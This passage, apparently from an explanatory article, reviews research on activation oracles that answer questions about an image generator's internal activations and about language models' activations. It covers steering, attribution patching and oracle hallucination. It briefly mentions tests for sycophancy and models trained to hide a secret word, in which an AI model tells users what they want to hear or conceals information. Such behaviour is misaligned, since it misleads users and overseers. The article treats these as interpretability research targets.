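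The grading also depends on other models. In the main test, Luna wrote the questions and reference answers, then graded the oracle's answers. Gemini agreed with Luna's grades on more than 90% of those answers, so a bias toward Luna's own wording can't explain much of the result. But both judges saw only the question, the reference answer and the oracle's answer, so neither could catch mistakes in Luna's reference answers. The oracle may well have learned to repeat those mistakes. The researchers say that no one has compared the judges' grades with human grades.

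### Layout early, colour later

The oracles also did better than all three controls at steps 13 and 21. Accuracy on details in the prompt stayed roughly level, while accuracy on details the prompt left open tended to rise.

Luna sorted the open questions into 12 categories. Answers about the arrangement of objects, the lighting and the viewpoint improved little after step 6, while those about textures, colours, clothing and exact object types improved much more. Answers about colour improved mainly between steps 6 and 13, and counting improved mainly between steps 13 and 21.

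The early layout agrees with what Chen's and Tinaz's groups found by other methods. Colour is harder to interpret. In Sammani's experiments, changing the prompt could alter colours only early on, yet here colours became easier to read later. Both could be true if the generator settles a colour before the activations hold it in a form that the oracle can use. Yamamoto and colleagues note that a wrong answer may mean either that the information is absent or that the oracle failed to extract it.

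Some of the differences could also come from training. The researchers trained a separate oracle for each step, and trained each only once, so a weak run at step 6 would look the same as information that arrives later. They studied only one generator.

The main finding has some independent support. In October 2026, Dahary and colleagues released a reader for the prompt stream, the other side of the same type of generator. According to Yamamoto and colleagues, this reader also recovered a good deal about the finished picture at early steps, although its questions covered only pictures of a single person.

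### Steering towards a different answer

To test whether the oracle had learned only accidental patterns, Yamamoto and colleagues adjusted the generator to change the oracle's answers and looked at the resulting pictures. If the patterns were accidental, the pictures shouldn't change in the intended way.

To get pencil sketches, for example, they use the question "What medium is the image made in?", with "Pencil" as the desired answer and "Photography" as the undesired one. Write ℓ(a⁺) and ℓ(a⁻) for the average log-probability per token that the oracle gives to each. Training then minimises

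log(1 + exp(−(ℓ(a⁺) − ℓ(a⁻))))

averaged over three questions. If the desired answer starts at −3 and the undesired one at −1, the loss is log(1 + e²), or about 2.13. If training brings them to −0.5 and −3.5, it falls to 0.05. The oracle's weights stay fixed. The gradient passes back through the oracle into the generator, where it trains a small adapter on the attention layers. A second term keeps the oracle's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to what they were.

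One comparison method, Concept Sliders, trains a similar adapter from a pair of phrases, such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as a photograph". Another keeps the oracle's training objective but uses the vision-language model, which sees the preview at step 6. The researchers tried eight attributes, including watercolour, anime, golden-hour light and rain, on 32 prompts each, and Luna judged whether the attribute was present. A method can pass this test by replacing the whole scene, so the researchers limited the average change to the pictures, measured by a network called DreamSim.

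| Method | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.4 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 0.164 | 0.273 | 0.312 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.168 | 0.566 | 0.758 |
| Oracle | 0.406 | 0.676 | 0.812 |

The oracle's lead over Concept Sliders is large at the tightest limit and small at the loosest. Its exact size at 0.3 is uncertain because the researchers tried six adapter strengths for the oracle, from 0.5 to 4, but only four for Concept Sliders, none below 1. When no tested strength helped within the limit, as with Concept Sliders on pencil sketches, they used the score of the unchanged pictures. Testing more strengths might have found one that worked. For every method, the researchers also chose the strengths using the same 32 prompts on which they reported success.

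The comparison with the vision-language model is more informative, because both methods were tested at the same strengths. The vision-language model's adapter barely worked for drawing styles. When the target was a minimal composition, it replaced the scene with a close-up of a glowing display, much as an unrestricted search finds pictures that a classifier scores highly but that do not show the object. The oracle's gradient usually led to the intended change, so its answers must depend on something in the activations that affects the picture. A probe's accuracy cannot establish this. But the eight attributes are broad, and most concern the style or tone of the whole picture, so these results tell us little about whether the oracle is reliable on details such as the number of chairs.

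### Finding the parts behind an answer

The oracle's answers don't explain how the generator produces a detail, but their gradients can suggest where to look. Yamamoto and colleagues start with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a red door and a blue door, and generate both pictures from the same noise. They measure how strongly the oracle favours one answer over the other:

M = ℓ("red") − ℓ("blue")

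They then score each component c of the generator by

score = (w_red − w_blue) · g

where w is the component's output in each generation and g is the gradient of M with respect to that output, averaged over 32 points between the two generations. Suppose a component's output is (2, 1) for the red door and (0, 1) for the blue one, and g is (0.3, 0.5). The score is 2 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.6. The second number has a larger gradient but contributes nothing, because it is the same in both generations.

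The method, *attribution patching*, only estimates a component's effect. To test the estimates, the researchers took the highest-scoring of 1,375 components, which include attention heads and MLPs, and replaced their outputs at all 28 steps with those from the other generation. They used 16 new pairs of prompts for each of five attributes. A swap succeeded if Luna judged that the attribute had changed and the picture wasn't broken.

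| Components chosen by | Top 4 | Top 8 | Top 16 | Top 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Vision-language model | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| Oracle | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

With four components, the oracle's choices changed the attribute in 45 of 80 pictures, and random choices changed it in 6. The random components were of the same kinds as the oracle's, so the difference isn't just that MLPs matter more than attention heads. The oracle's lead over the vision-language model comes mostly from two attributes, the style of the picture and whether the subject is wet. For the main subject, the two methods tied at 4, 8 and 16 components.

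MLPs in the early blocks, especially the first, scored highly for every attribute, so a successful swap doesn't mean that a component is specific to one attribute. The first MLP processes the incoming latent directly, so replacing its output probably carries over much of the other picture along with the colour of its door.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained steering adapters on only eight components at a time. Steering succeeded in 34.4% of pictures when the components were chosen for the target attribute, 16.9% when they were chosen for a different attribute, and 8.1% when they were chosen at random. Some components therefore seem to matter more for one attribute than another, but those chosen for a different attribute still achieved about half the success rate.

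The scores also show that the prompt's influence declines as denoising proceeds. Mazur's group found the same pattern in the same generator using transcoders. Because the two methods have little in common, their agreement is fairly good evidence of the decline.

### Invented answers

An activation oracle can sound fluent even when it is wrong. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) used oracles released by Karvonen's group to interpret a language model as it solved problems. In one set of tests, 49.4% of the answers were too vague to be useful. One example was that the model was "uncertain about its calculations". Other answers were specific but wrong. While the model worked on a problem about arranging plates, the oracle answered that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". When the researchers asked which number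 the model was about to produce, the oracle kept answering 10 or 12, even when the correct number was 138 or −8,369.

Correct answers can be misleading too. These oracles were trained partly to predict nearby words, so they may recover the text around an activation and answer from that, which Jakkli and colleagues call *text inversion*. To test for it, they gave the subject model either a complete problem or one with a necessary fact missing, and took activations at points where the wording was identical. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing. An oracle may also answer from prior knowledge. On topics censored in China, an oracle without activations did at least as well as one with them.

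The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that researchers routinely include a test without activations. Yamamoto and colleagues ran such a test. For an image generator, the counterpart of text inversion is recovering the prompt, and their experiments only partly rule this out.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, replied that better training fixes some of these faults. They wrote new questions that are hard to answer from the nearby text, and supplied activations from several layers. With these and other changes, the score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They also argued that some of the poor results came from the scoring. On a test for *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right half the time because it tended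 to answer "No" to everything. But in 83% of comparisons, it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a sycophantic response than for an ordinary one.

This may not explain the whole disagreement, since Jakkli's team had also reported a ranking score for sycophancy, which reached only 0.60. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that their improved oracles "still hallucinate frequently".

Users could tolerate some wrong answers from an oracle if they could tell which ones to doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on secret words, which they got right 17% to 65% of the time. Asking an oracle for its confidence as a number was useless, and one gave 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better. When the researchers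 could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better still.

Bauer's group found the same with ten samples. Keeping an answer only when at least eight samples agreed on it raised accuracy on secret words from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases with an answer. Checking for agreement also can't reveal a consistent error, because an oracle that answers "10" to every sum will give the same answer in every sample.

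Training can even create a blind spot. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on the activations of language models that were hiding a word, expecting the oracles to become specialists. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle recovered the word 94% of the time, one trained on a model hiding a different word 71%, and one trained on a model hiding the same word 35%. Probes could still find the word inside that last oracle, so the information had reached it but did not appear in its answers.

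Another approach is to test how much of an activation's information a description contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. A description that leaves out something important should produce a poor copy, but an invented detail may survive if it does little harm to the copy. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) examines whether a richer form of feedback can reward information that simply comparing the copy with the original misses.

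All of this evidence concerns language models, but the image oracle's training gives reason to expect similar problems. Its training questions had definite answers, and the researchers discarded answers such as "unknown", so it had little chance to learn to say that a detail is still unsettled at step 6. Repeating each question, as Torrielli and Bauer did, would be an easy way to find the answers that are mostly guesses.

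Blind spots would be harder to detect. Luna's instructions were to avoid questions about things that are the same in almost every case. This is a sensible way to prevent guessing, but it gave the oracle little practice in reporting properties that all of Stable Diffusion's pictures share. An engineer looking for a fault that affects all of the generator's output, like the smears that Bau's group traced to 20 units, would be asking about such a property.
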